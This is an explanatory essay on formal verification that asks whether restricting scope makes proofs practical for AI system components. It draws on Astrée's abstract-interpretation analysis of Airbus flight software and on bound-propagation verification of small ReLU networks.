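# Can restricting scope make formal verification of AI system components practical?

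## Formal verification and the parts of an AI system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property in every case covered by the proof's assumptions. The system may be a program, a circuit or a neural network, and the precise statement to be proved is called the specification. Aviation adopted such proofs early. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aircraft makers use them to check flight software, under certification rules that have allowed formal proofs since the 2010s.

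That success came partly because the designers of Astrée, an analyzer now used on aircraft code, gave up on handling all programs well and built a tool for one kind of code. This is an example of scope restriction, which here means limiting the programs, inputs, architectures or properties that a verifier must handle. It is an open question how far scope restriction would help with frontier AI systems, meaning leading general-purpose models together with the software that runs them and connects them to tools. Nobody has a specification for such a system as a whole, but engineers can specify and check its components separately because each has its own inputs and outputs.

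Developers mostly rely on testing instead, which means running a system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Even very small programs can have too many inputs to try them all, so testers try a sample. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 585 years. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, point out that testing is expensive for complex systems and cannot prove failure impossible. A sample is often good enough, but it is least reassuring when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker is looking for a case the testers missed.

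A proof covers all inputs at once by reasoning about them in general. For example, one line of algebra shows that the square of a whole number is never negative, without checking each number. But a proof is guaranteed to hold only when its assumptions do. This one assumes that integers can be arbitrarily large, and a machine that stores them in 32 bits typically computes 50,000 times 50,000 as −1,794,967,296 because the true result does not fit. Urban and Miné note that real tools often have similar limits, such as treating a computer's rounded decimals as exact real numbers, and that a tool's makers must state them openly.

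### Why no verifier can handle everything

No tool can determine, for every program and every property, whether the program has that property. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In 1953 Henry Rice generalized the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack.

A perfect detector of division by zero is impossible because it would solve the halting problem. If we take any program P that contains no divisions and add a last line that divides 5 by 0, the new program divides by zero exactly when P reaches its end. The detector could therefore determine whether every such P stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. His theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so one could in principle check them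 all, but Urban and Miné say of programs with 32-bit variables that tracking the exact sets of possible values is extremely computationally demanding at best.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, model a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and a claim about it, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know". The verifier is sound if it returns "true" only when the claim holds, and complete if it returns "true" whenever the claim holds. Their version of Rice's theorem shows that, for claims about a program's input-output behaviour, a verifier can be both sound and complete only if the claims are trivial. They also observe that a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound. The value of a sound tool therefore depends on how many true claims it manages to prove.

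Urban and Miné list three ways to live with the theorem, each of which gives something up:

- Full automation. Proof assistants, such as Lean or Rocq, check every step of a formal proof and can handle very rich properties, but the proof has to come largely from outside the tool.
- Generality. Model checkers explore every state of a finite model. They are automatic, sound and complete for that model, and somebody has to make sure that the model matches the real system.
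- Completeness. Static analyzers examine source code without running it and approximate what it can do. They sometimes raise a false alarm, a warning about an error that cannot occur in any run.

So a verifier that is both sound and automatic must either refuse some programs or raise false alarms on some correct ones. How much the false alarms matter depends on the use. A compiler that removes unnecessary safety checks can miss 5 to 15% of them and still work well enough, since the leftover checks slow the program only a little. Someone who has to show that no error is possible must deal with every alarm by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a false-alarm rate of only 5% would create several person-years of work for software of a few hundred thousand lines.

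### Abstract interpretation

Many sound static analyzers are based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyzer runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values, so one analysis covers all executions. The kind of description is called an abstract domain. In the simplest useful one, the interval domain, the analyzer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

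Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, works through a loop that fits on three lines:

```
a = 0; b = 0
while a < 100:
    a = a + 1; b = b + 1
```

The analyzer tries to find bounds on a and b that hold every time the program reaches the `while` test. On first arrival, both variables lie in [0, 0]. One trip through the loop gives [1, 1] for both, and the analyzer merges this with [0, 0] to get [0, 1], because the bounds must also cover the first arrival. The next trip gives [0, 2], and so on. After 101 rounds, the interval for a stabilizes at [0, 100], because the test stops a from going higher. The interval for b keeps growing, because the interval domain doesn't record any relation between a and b. As far as the analyzer can determine, a could still be below 100 when b is already 100, so it applies the loop body again and gets [0,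 101] for b, then [0, 102], without end.

Widening avoids an endless series of rounds. The usual rule is to replace any bound that has moved since the last round with infinity. After the second round both upper bounds have moved, so both intervals become [0, +∞]. The analyzer then runs another round to check these bounds. The loop test cuts a down to [0, 99], the loop body raises it to [1, 100], and merging with the starting value gives [0, 100], which lies inside the previous bounds. For b, the result is [0, +∞] again. Neither interval has grown, so the analysis can stop after three rounds and keep the tighter [0, 100] for a.

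Widening rules need to be applied with care. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) gives an example in which a legitimate widening, applied only every other round to a loop that adds 1 forever, produces intervals that keep growing. Blanchet and colleagues use a gentler rule that moves a bound through a list of preset thresholds before sending it to infinity. This often finds a finite bound that would be missed by going straight to infinity.

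When the loop ends, the analyzer has a = 100, which is exact, and b somewhere between 0 and infinity. In every real run b is also 100. If the next line used b to pick an entry from a table with 101 entries, numbered from 0, the analyzer would report a possible access beyond the end of the table. This false alarm occurs because intervals describe each variable separately, so they cannot express the fact that a and b are always equal. A domain that can express linear relations between variables (the polyhedra domain is the classic one) can state a = b and avoid the alarm. However, it takes more computing time, which for polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

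An analyzer can also lose precision within a single expression, even without a loop. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of x − 0.2x, where x lies in [0, 1]. The analyzer first finds that 0.2x lies in [0, 0.2]. It then subtracts the intervals by pairing their extremes, so the lowest possible result is 0 − 0.2 and the highest is 1 − 0, which gives [−0.2, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.8], because the expression equals 0.8x. The computed lower bound would require x to be 0 and 1 at once. The analysis is still sound, because [−0.2, 1] contains every value that can occur, but if the next operation were a square root, the analyzer would warn about negative numbers that never arise.

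The fix here is to simplify the expression to 0.8x before evaluating it, with an allowance for rounding. A person noticed the pattern and added a rule for it to the tool. The same loss occurs in bound propagation, which passes bounds through the layers of a neural network, because each layer adds and subtracts quantities that all depend on the same inputs. The patterns are much harder to see in a network.

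Theory suggests that restricting the programs helps. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result that, for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision and great efficiency. A finite class is of little practical use because engineers keep writing new programs. The researchers hypothesized that they could analyze an infinite but specific class, whose programs share coding habits, nearly as precisely and efficiently.

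### What a deployed system consists of

When people say "the AI", they usually mean the weights, the numbers in a neural network that are learned during training. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot says it is the largest model whose weights are open to the public.

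Neural networks are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because it is hard to tell what their weights compute. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, so verification is possible in principle. He then compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output. In the first, all the weights are 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has the same layout but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Given 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, given 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and given 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. It seems to return roughly the larger input, but it is hard to say what it computes. An engineer who meets a false alarm in ordinary code can read the lines around it and work out which fact the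 analyzer is missing, but this is already hard with ten numbers like those in the second network.

Many systems also screen text with small classifiers, which label a request or an answer as acceptable or not. These classifiers are learned too, and typically have between tens of millions and a few billion weights, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the largest models. Their output is also much simpler, often a single score.

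Everything else is ordinary code, including the inference software that loads the weights, schedules users' requests and runs the calculations. LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, has grown to nearly 300,000 lines of Python. That count excludes any code in other languages. The same project has published a compact engine, Mini-SGLang, which has about 5,000 lines and, according to the project, keeps the main techniques that make SGLang fast. This is encouraging for verification, because much of SGLang's size evidently comes from the range of things it supports.

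File and input parsers turn documents, images and structured messages into data that the rest of the system can use. Their input comes from strangers, and they range from a few thousand lines of code for a simple format to hundreds of thousands for a complicated one. The sandbox keeps code that the model writes or runs from reaching the rest of the machine. Its size depends heavily on what is counted as part of it. A minimal virtual machine monitor may have tens of thousands of lines, while a container relies on the whole operating-system kernel, which for Linux means tens of millions. The smallest part is usually the action gate, which uses fixed rules to allow or block each action an AI agent proposes. The gate itself can be written in a few hundred or a few thousand lines, though the list of rules may be long.

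### Four things to restrict

One way to restrict scope is to design a verifier for programs that follow certain rules. The verifier may reject other programs or handle them badly. The control software that Blanchet and colleagues studied never requests new memory while running, uses pointers only to pass arguments to functions, and contains no function that calls itself. Each of these restrictions removes something that is hard to analyze. However, the guarantee covers only programs that follow the rules, so programmers have to keep to them.

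One way to narrow the scope of verification is to restrict the inputs. For a neural network, a common choice is to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one. The proof does not cover inputs beyond that distance. For ordinary programs, the related method of bounded model checking examines only runs up to a fixed length. It can find errors early in a run but, as Urban and Miné stress, cannot show that longer runs are free of them.

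Restricting a neural network's architecture, or how it is built, can change which questions about it are decidable. Bollig's notes contain a proof that a verifier can settle any question about feed-forward networks that is written in a certain language of linear arithmetic. In these networks, signals pass once from input to output through simple units. For recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in and can read inputs of any length, even the basic question of whether the network accepts any input is undecidable. Settling a decidable question can still take a long time, and a designer who picks an architecture because it is easy to verify may have to accept a less capable network.

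Finally, one can restrict the property to be proved. Blanchet and colleagues set out to prove only that a program never performs an illegal operation, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. The rules of the programming language already define these errors, so nobody has to write a specification. However, a program that passes can still steer the aircraft the wrong way. For learned components, there is often little choice but to prove a more limited property, because the one people care about has no precise statement. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Anyone who could define mathematically which images show a dog would probably not need the network. One can specify that a small change to the picture doesn't change the answer, but this is a much weaker claim than that the answer is correct.

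In practice, verification projects combine restrictions. Besides limiting the programs and the property, Blanchet and colleagues supplied ranges for some of the hardware inputs and a maximum running time. How many of these restrictions developers can apply depends on the part of the AI system. They can rewrite a parser or an action gate to suit a verifier, and they can choose a new classifier's architecture before training it. In an existing frontier model, training has already fixed the network, so they can restrict only the inputs and the property.

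## How Astrée verified flight-control software

In November 2003, Astrée analyzed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, and raised no alarms. This software translates the pilot's commands into movements of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Cousot (2007), in *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, describes the result as a world first. A year later, Astrée also raised no alarms on the software of the larger A380. Cousot's talk reports that an unnamed commercial analyzer took 3.5 days on the A340 code and raised 4,200 alarms, while Astrée took 40 minutes. Cousot helped design Astrée and chose the comparison, so it may favor Astrée, but the difference in alarms is very large. Most of that difference came from tailoring Astrée to one program family, a class of programs that share coding rules and structure.

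### The programs and the property

A proprietary tool generates most of this C code from diagrams that control engineers draw. In the diagrams, boxes represent operations such as sums, delays and filters, and wires carry signals between them. Every program in the family therefore has the same structure. It initializes its variables and enters an endless loop. On each pass, it reads the sensors, updates its internal state, sends commands to the actuators and waits for the next clock tick. The ticks typically come 10 milliseconds apart.

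The coding rules described earlier make the analysis much simpler. Because no function calls itself, Astrée can analyze a function afresh at each call, as if its code were pasted there. With recursion, this process might never end. The rule on memory means that all variables are known before the analysis starts, and the rule on pointers usually lets Astrée determine which variable a pointer refers to. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas add that the designers fix the order of all tasks in advance, so no task can interrupt another.

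In other ways, the family is hard to analyze. The A340 program has about 10,000 global variables, and feedback loops connect many of them, so Blanchet and colleagues found that they could not ignore any part of the program without causing false alarms. They also had to analyze the code as it was, because Airbus could not change its production process for them, even to replace a library function with an equivalent one that was easier to analyze. They had no access to the original diagrams.

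Astrée was designed to rule out run-time errors, which are illegal operations such as arithmetic overflows. Cousot gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 after an overflow in code reused from Ariane 4.

### Why a 5% false-alarm rate was unusable

Cousot gives the example of a program with 500,000 operations that could in principle fail. An analyzer that raises false alarms on 1% of them would produce 5,000 false alarms, and one that does so on 5% would produce 25,000. An engineer has to trace each alarm backwards through the program to decide whether any real run could lead to the error. Engineers can make mistakes in this work and leave a real error in the aircraft.

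Alarms can also hide other errors. In an example from Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, a program writes 0 to entry i of a four-entry array, where i is between 0 and 10, and then divides by a variable x that equals 1. Astrée warns that i may be too large for the write, but it does not warn about the division. In a real run, a write beyond the end of the array could overwrite x with 0 and make the division fail. Astrée does not analyze this case because the C standard does not define what a program does after such an error. It continues only with runs in which i is at most 3.

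If an engineer wrongly dismisses the alarm about the write, the proof therefore also has a gap at the division. This is why Airbus wanted so few alarms and required its engineers to resolve every one. Engineers who use a tool only to find bugs can leave some alarms unexamined.

### Removing false alarms one cause at a time

Blanchet and colleagues started from an analyzer they had built for smaller programs, and from one program in the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error. That record didn't prove the program was free of errors, but it made it reasonable to treat every alarm as false. With a new program, the team would have had to check whether each alarm was real.

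The first analysis raised 1,200 alarms. The researchers picked a few and traced each one back to the point where the analysis had lost precision. Sometimes the existing abstract domains could express the missing fact but the analyzer had failed to find it, so the team improved the treatment of some operation or changed the widening rule. When no domain could express the fact, they designed a new one. After each change, they reran the analysis and started on the remaining alarms. A single fix typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds, because the same pattern occurred in many places and an imprecise bound at one point made everything computed from it imprecise too.

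The team did this work by hand, but they wanted the tool's later users to do as little of it as possible. They therefore made many choices adjustable, an approach they call parametrization. For example, a user can set how many passes through a loop Astrée analyzes separately before it looks for bounds that cover the rest. The team automated the harder choices, such as which variables to relate to each other.

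### Clocks, octagons and decision trees

Many of the early alarms concerned counters. If a program adds 1 to a counter whenever some event happens, intervals give no upper limit, so the analyzer warns that the counter may overflow. But in the real system, the counter rises by at most 1 per tick. The clock domain adds a hidden variable that counts ticks, and keeps bounds on each ordinary variable plus the clock and on each ordinary variable minus the clock. Astrée can then prove that the counter minus the clock never exceeds the counter's starting value.

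The user then supplies the longest time the system can run without a restart. Ten hours at 100 ticks per second is 3.6 million ticks, so a counter that starts at 0 stays far below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. Without the time limit, the alarm would be correct, because a counter that increased at every tick would overflow after about 248 days.

In *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues describe a later domain that uses the same limit to control rounding errors. Suppose a loop divides a variable by a constant and then multiplies it by the same constant. In exact arithmetic the variable would not change, but in 32-bit arithmetic each pass may add a relative error of about one part in ten million. Over 3.6 million ticks, the bound on the variable grows by a factor of about 1.43, still small enough to rule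 out an overflow.

The octagon domain records limits on the sum or difference of two variables, such as x − y ≤ 5. It is named for the shape these limits enclose, which has up to eight sides when there are two variables. Octagons would remove the false alarm from the earlier loop in which a and b rise together, because a − b ≤ 0 and b − a ≤ 0 imply that a = b. They are less expressive than polyhedra but much faster to compute with, since the time they take grows only with the cube of the number of variables.

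Even computation that grows with the cube of the number of variables is too much for a whole flight-control program. After Astrée splits up the arrays, the A340 code has over 21,000 variables, and 21,000 cubed is about nine trillion. The team therefore used 2,600 small octagons, each covering a pack of variables that appear together in simple arithmetic or tests within one block of code. The packs averaged four variables each. Astrée keeps no octagon relation between variables that never share a pack, which could make the analysis less precise, but the researchers found that larger packs did not improve precision on this family of programs.

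Only 400 of the 2,600 octagons helped. Rerunning the analysis with just those cut the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes. The team could safely reuse the list of useful octagons after the program changed, because leaving out an octagon can cause a false alarm but never hide a real error. They ran a full analysis at night to update the list and used the faster version during the day.

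The team sometimes accepted a weaker fact when it was good enough. One piece of code limits how fast a signal can rise. If the new value X exceeds an earlier value Z by more than V, the program uses Z + V instead. An octagon can't represent the exact condition because it involves three variables. Astrée replaces V by its known range, which still gives limits on the difference between the output and Z. Those limits were enough to rule out later overflows, so the team did not need a domain that takes more computation.

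The generated code often stores the result of a test in a boolean, a variable that is either true or false, and uses it much later. For example, a program may set B to record whether X is 0, do something else, and then divide by X only if B is false. The division is safe, but an analyzer that treats B and X separately will raise an alarm. Astrée handles this with decision trees, which keep one set of bounds for when B is true and another for when it is false.

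The number of cases in a pack can double with each boolean added. At first the team allowed four booleans per pack and followed only simple copies from one boolean to another, which removed dozens of false alarms. They could remove more by following complicated conditions, but some packs then grew to 36 booleans, which allows up to 2³⁶ cases, or about 69 billion. They settled on a cap of three booleans, or at most eight cases, and found it both fast and precise. No theoretical reason favours three, but it worked on these programs. The designers of a tool for all C programs would have had no comparable way to choose a cap.

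### Ellipsoids for digital filters

A digital filter smooths a signal by combining each new reading with earlier outputs. The common second-order filter uses the last two. If X is the latest output, Y the one before it and t the new input, the program computes

X′ = aX − bY + t

and then moves X into Y and X′ into X. Suppose that a = 1.5, b = 0.7, the input t is never larger than 1 in size, and both X and Y start at 0.

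With intervals, the largest possible size of the new output is 1.5 times the bound on X, plus 0.7 times the bound on Y, plus 1. The bounds on successive outputs are 1, 2.5, 5.45, 10.9 and 21.2, and they keep growing by a factor of nearly 1.9. After about 140 passes they exceed the largest number that a 32-bit float can hold. Real outputs stay far smaller, because each step of the interval calculation combines the largest possible X with the largest possible Y of opposite sign, and the filter cannot keep producing such pairs. Octagons don't help either. Cousot points out that no interval or octagon is stable for such a filter, meaning that the filter can move some points from inside the shape to outside it.

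An ellipse can be stable. Consider the quantity

Q = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y².

Without any input, t is 0 and one pass of the filter replaces (X, Y) with (1.5X − 0.7Y, X). Substituting these new values into the formula gives exactly 0.7 times the old Q, so Q falls by 30% on each pass, whatever X and Y are.

The input is easier to account for using the square root of Q, which behaves like a distance from the origin. Each pass first multiplies this distance by √0.7, or about 0.8367, and the input then adds at most 1. A distance of at most r therefore becomes at most 0.8367r + 1, which is no larger than r as long as r is at least 1/(1 − 0.8367), or about 6.12. Squaring 6.12 gives about 37.5, so once Q is at most 37.5, it stays there.

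Blanchet and colleagues prove this for any filter with 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b. If |t| ≤ T, the filter preserves the constraint X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k for every k ≥ (T/(1 − √b))². The points satisfying the constraint form a filled ellipse, in which the largest X is 2√(bk/(4b − a²)), or about 13.8 with the numbers above.

For the worst possible inputs, the true maximum is about 9.3, so the ellipse overestimates it by nearly half. This hardly matters when the aim is to prove that a variable stays below 3.4 × 10³⁸, although a chain of many filters would multiply the excess. Astrée also has to allow for rounding, which the algebra above ignores. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correction adds only about a millionth to the shrinking factor of 0.8367. The real code also sometimes resets X and Y to new values. Since any larger k also works, Astrée can choose an ellipse big enough to contain them.

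The researchers found the ellipse by studying a few examples by hand. They then wrote a domain that reads a and b from any code of the same form and finds a suitable k, so it also handled filters that nobody had inspected. Other tools of the time could refine abstractions automatically after a false alarm, but Blanchet and colleagues argue that the hard part was automating the discovery of something like the ellipse. Bertrane and colleagues explain that surrounding the ellipse with many straight lines wouldn't avoid this difficulty, because choosing the lines is almost as hard as finding the ellipse.

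Later versions of Astrée handle more complicated filters. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010), in *Astrée*, show one with the same coefficients, 1.5 and 0.7, that also combines the current input with the previous two. In their example, the input climbs towards 350. If one adds up the largest contributions of the three inputs, the ellipse gives a bound of about 7,700 on the output, whereas Astrée's bound is about 1,418. Bertrane and colleagues explain that the newer domain tracks the exact effect of the most recent inputs, whose contributions partly cancel, and uses the ellipse only for the rest.

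These domains and some smaller changes cut the number of alarms on the A340 program from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The number reached zero later in 2003. The facts Astrée established about the main loop filled a text file of over 4.5 megabytes and involved more than 16,000 numerical constants, at most 550 of which appeared in the program. Writing these facts by hand, as engineers might have to with a proof assistant, would have been impractical.

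### How Airbus engineers reached zero alarms

The team that built Astrée also did the early analyses, so these did not show whether anyone else could use the tool. Delmas and Souyris tried it at Airbus on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each complete analysis took about six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms.

The engineers found that many of the alarms came from a small routine called SYNC. In one place its input ranged from about −5,000 to 6,700, but Astrée's range for the output was about 200 times as wide. After that output passed through a second copy of SYNC, the range covered every number a 32-bit float can hold. None of the tool's settings helped. The engineers extracted a small example and sent it to the developers, who found that Astrée was widening too often in this routine and supplied a new version with an option to widen half as often. With that version, 327 alarms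 remained.

The next group of alarms came from a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. The function divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, which was always more than 1 in the case the engineers examined. Astrée had a range of possible positions for each entry but did not track how the two positions were related. It therefore could not rule out that both were the same entry, which would make the divisor 0. This time the engineers could fix the problem themselves. They inserted an instruction to analyze the code separately for each position in the table and merge the results afterwards, which left 11 alarms.

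Some of the alarms were real. One piece of code checks that two hardware registers both hold at least 25, then divides by their sum. The registers can change at any moment, so both may have dropped to 0 between the check and the division. Souyris and Delmas describe another real alarm, raised because the program stores 3,090,427,953 in a variable that can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard doesn't guarantee it, so the engineers suggest rewriting one constant.

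Delmas and Souyris conclude that a non-expert user from industry can reduce the number of alarms to zero. This seems fair, except that they needed the developers for SYNC. They had to understand the principles behind the tool, as they report all users must, but they never had to supply the proof. An instruction to split the analysis into cases can make Astrée slower or more precise, but a badly chosen one cannot make it accept a faulty program.

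### Programs outside the family

The same engineers also tried Astrée on a program that converts data between formats on board the aircraft. This program also runs in a clocked loop, but it does little floating-point arithmetic and relies on large tables of settings. Astrée raised few false alarms, but adding instructions was not enough to remove one of them, so Astrée's developers had to improve how the interval and octagon domains exchange information.

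Delmas and Souyris consider this a normal part of using such a tool. They warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise, so the supplier must be ready to extend it. Kästner and colleagues, some of whom work for AbsInt, the company that has sold Astrée since 2009, report that users rarely have to change the settings as a program evolves. Both can be right, because most updates to a flight-control program rearrange familiar operations, while an update that introduces a new kind of calculation may need a new domain.

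Bertrane and colleagues applied Astrée to a 14,000-line safety program for the European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo spacecraft. The program represents rotations as quaternions, groups of four numbers whose squares should add up to 1, but rounding errors gradually move the sum away from 1. The team gave Astrée a domain that tracks the size of each quaternion, and Astrée then proved the program free of run-time errors in under an hour. The proof covers a C version that engineers generated for the study, not the operational software, which was in Ada.

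Concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once and share memory, are much harder to analyze because the scheduler may switch between tasks at almost any point, and the analysis has to cover every possible order. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Miné's *AstréeA* describes an analyzer for concurrent avionics software, built on Astrée's code. The target programs have about a dozen tasks and more than 1.5 million lines.

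AstréeA analyzes one task at a time. For each shared variable, the first version collected the range of values that other tasks might store in it and assumed that any of these values could appear at any moment. This kept the analysis to a few tens of hours but produced a few tens of thousands of alarms. The team then refined the analysis as before, partly by using the fact that the real system has a single processor core and always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, which rules out many orders of execution.

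AstréeA's designers had years of experience and much of Astrée's code to build on, but one change in the family of programs, from a single sequence of tasks to several at once, still brought back tens of thousands of alarms. By 2015 they had reduced these to about a thousand. Each remaining alarm could still be a real error, so the result was not yet a proof. AbsInt has since added an analysis of concurrent programs to the commercial tool.

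### What the proof assumed and left out

Astrée assumes that the input ranges and maximum running time the user supplies are correct, and Bertrane and colleagues advise users to review them very carefully. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof does not cover what happens next.

Astrée assumes that the machine rounds floating-point numbers according to the IEEE 754 standard. Blanchet and colleagues note that the compiler must not use certain instructions that multiply and add in one step, because they can give slightly different results. Kästner and colleagues explain that Astrée allows for the worst case among all the standard's rounding modes, so it does not need to assume a particular one.

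The C code that Astrée analyzes also differs from what runs on the aircraft. Before their first analysis, Delmas and Souyris rewrote some assembly-language functions in C, removed others, and replaced the sine and cosine functions with stand-ins that return any number from −1 to 1. The proof covers the program only if these replacements allow for everything the originals can do. A faulty compiler could also turn correct C into a program that crashes. Bertrane and colleagues discuss remedies, such as proving the compiler correct or checking its output each time. Engineers need a separate tool to show that each pass of the main loop finishes before the next clock tick.

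Nobody used Astrée to prove the correctness of the control law, the rule that turns the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. The analysis has no model of how the aircraft responds, only ranges for the sensor values. It can show that a filter never overflows, but not that the aircraft remains stable when the program acts on the filter's output. According to Souyris and Delmas, Airbus addressed other requirements, such as timing and numerical accuracy, with other methods.

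### Five conditions of success

Bertrane and colleagues put the first three years of work, from 2001 to 2003, into building Astrée and fitting it to one family. The effort paid off because of five conditions, which can also help to judge whether the approach is likely to work for a component of an AI system:

- Regular code. The generator used the same few patterns throughout the program, so one new domain could remove hundreds of alarms. If every alarm had had its own cause, the team would have needed about 1,200 fixes.
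- A ready-made property. Because the C standard and the coding rules defined the errors, the team could spend its time on the proof and did not have to argue about whether the specification expressed what Airbus wanted.
- A trusted reference program. Ten years of service gave the researchers a good reason to blame the analyzer for each alarm, and a simple measure of progress.
- A stable family. The second family of flight-control programs took less work than the first because the team could reuse many of the domains, even though the software was more complex and its coding practices had changed.
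- A bounded environment. Sensors have physical limits and flights end. Without limits on the inputs and the running time, some of the filters and counters really could overflow, and no improvement to the analyzer would have removed those alarms.

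## Verifying small neural networks on bounded inputs

In some ways, a trained neural network is easier to analyze than flight-control software. A feedforward network has no loops or pointers and performs the same operations in the same order on every input, so an analyzer never needs widening. The network consists of layers. In Bollig's definition, each unit in a layer multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum.

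Most verification research uses the function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Once we know which units receive a positive sum, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyze. The difficulty is the number of combinations of positive and non-positive sums, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 ReLU units.

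### What the verifier has to prove

The property to be verified usually has the form "for every input in this box, the output satisfies this inequality". The box restricts the scope by setting a lower and an upper limit for each input.

Local robustness fits this form. An image classifier scores each category and picks the one with the highest score. The box contains all images that differ from a given image by at most a set amount at each pixel, and the inequalities require the correct category's score to stay above every other score.

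Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. In some of its problems, the input is a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and each number may change by up to two brightness levels out of 255. Even counting only whole brightness levels, this allows up to 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, which is too many to test one by one.

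The verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, an input in the box that breaks the inequality. A counterexample is more convenient than an alarm from Astrée because an engineer can run the network on it and see the failure directly. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before the time limit, the property remains undecided.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

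In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that decides every case, and finding one would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems.

One of those other problems is 3-SAT. It concerns logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. We can turn any such formula into a small network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause above becomes the unit

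ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C),

which outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 if at least one is true. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

The inputs could also take values like 0.5, which are neither true nor false. To exclude them, we add two units for each variable A and compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input in the box makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

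NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The contest includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all in 2026. NP-completeness still means that no one should expect any verifier to be fast on every network.

### Bound propagation by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLU units and the output

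y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Here y is the absolute value of x, so if x lies in [−1, 1], y is at most 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove this bound.

Since x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 1] for both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and [0, 2] for their sum. The upper bound of 2 is sound but too high to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The earlier example of x − 0.2x lost precision in the same way.

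A linear relaxation avoids this by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and the bound is exact.

The same idea works for any unit whose sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, using the line u(z − l)/(u − l). If z cannot be negative, or cannot be positive, the verifier needs no approximation, because ReLU is a straight line on that range.

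For a lower bound, the verifier can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, since these lines all stay on or below ReLU. The choice of slopes affects how tight the bound is. With slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, we get y ≥ x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel again and we get y ≥ 0, which is exact.

In a larger network there are many slopes to choose, and the best choice for one unit depends on the others. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, finds good slopes (the α in its name) by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks.

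Bound propagation applies such steps layer by layer. The verifier first finds limits on the sums in the first layer, which determine the lines it uses there. It then uses those lines to find limits for the second layer, and so on. It ends up with a linear formula in the inputs that bounds the output, and it only has to find the corner of the box where that formula is largest. These calculations are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, so they run well on the graphics processors (GPUs) that people also use to train networks.

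### Branch-and-bound

The verifier can also fix the interval calculation by splitting the box at x = 0. In the right half, −x is never positive, so the second unit outputs 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. The left half gives the same result with the two units swapped. Both halves satisfy the property, so the whole box does.

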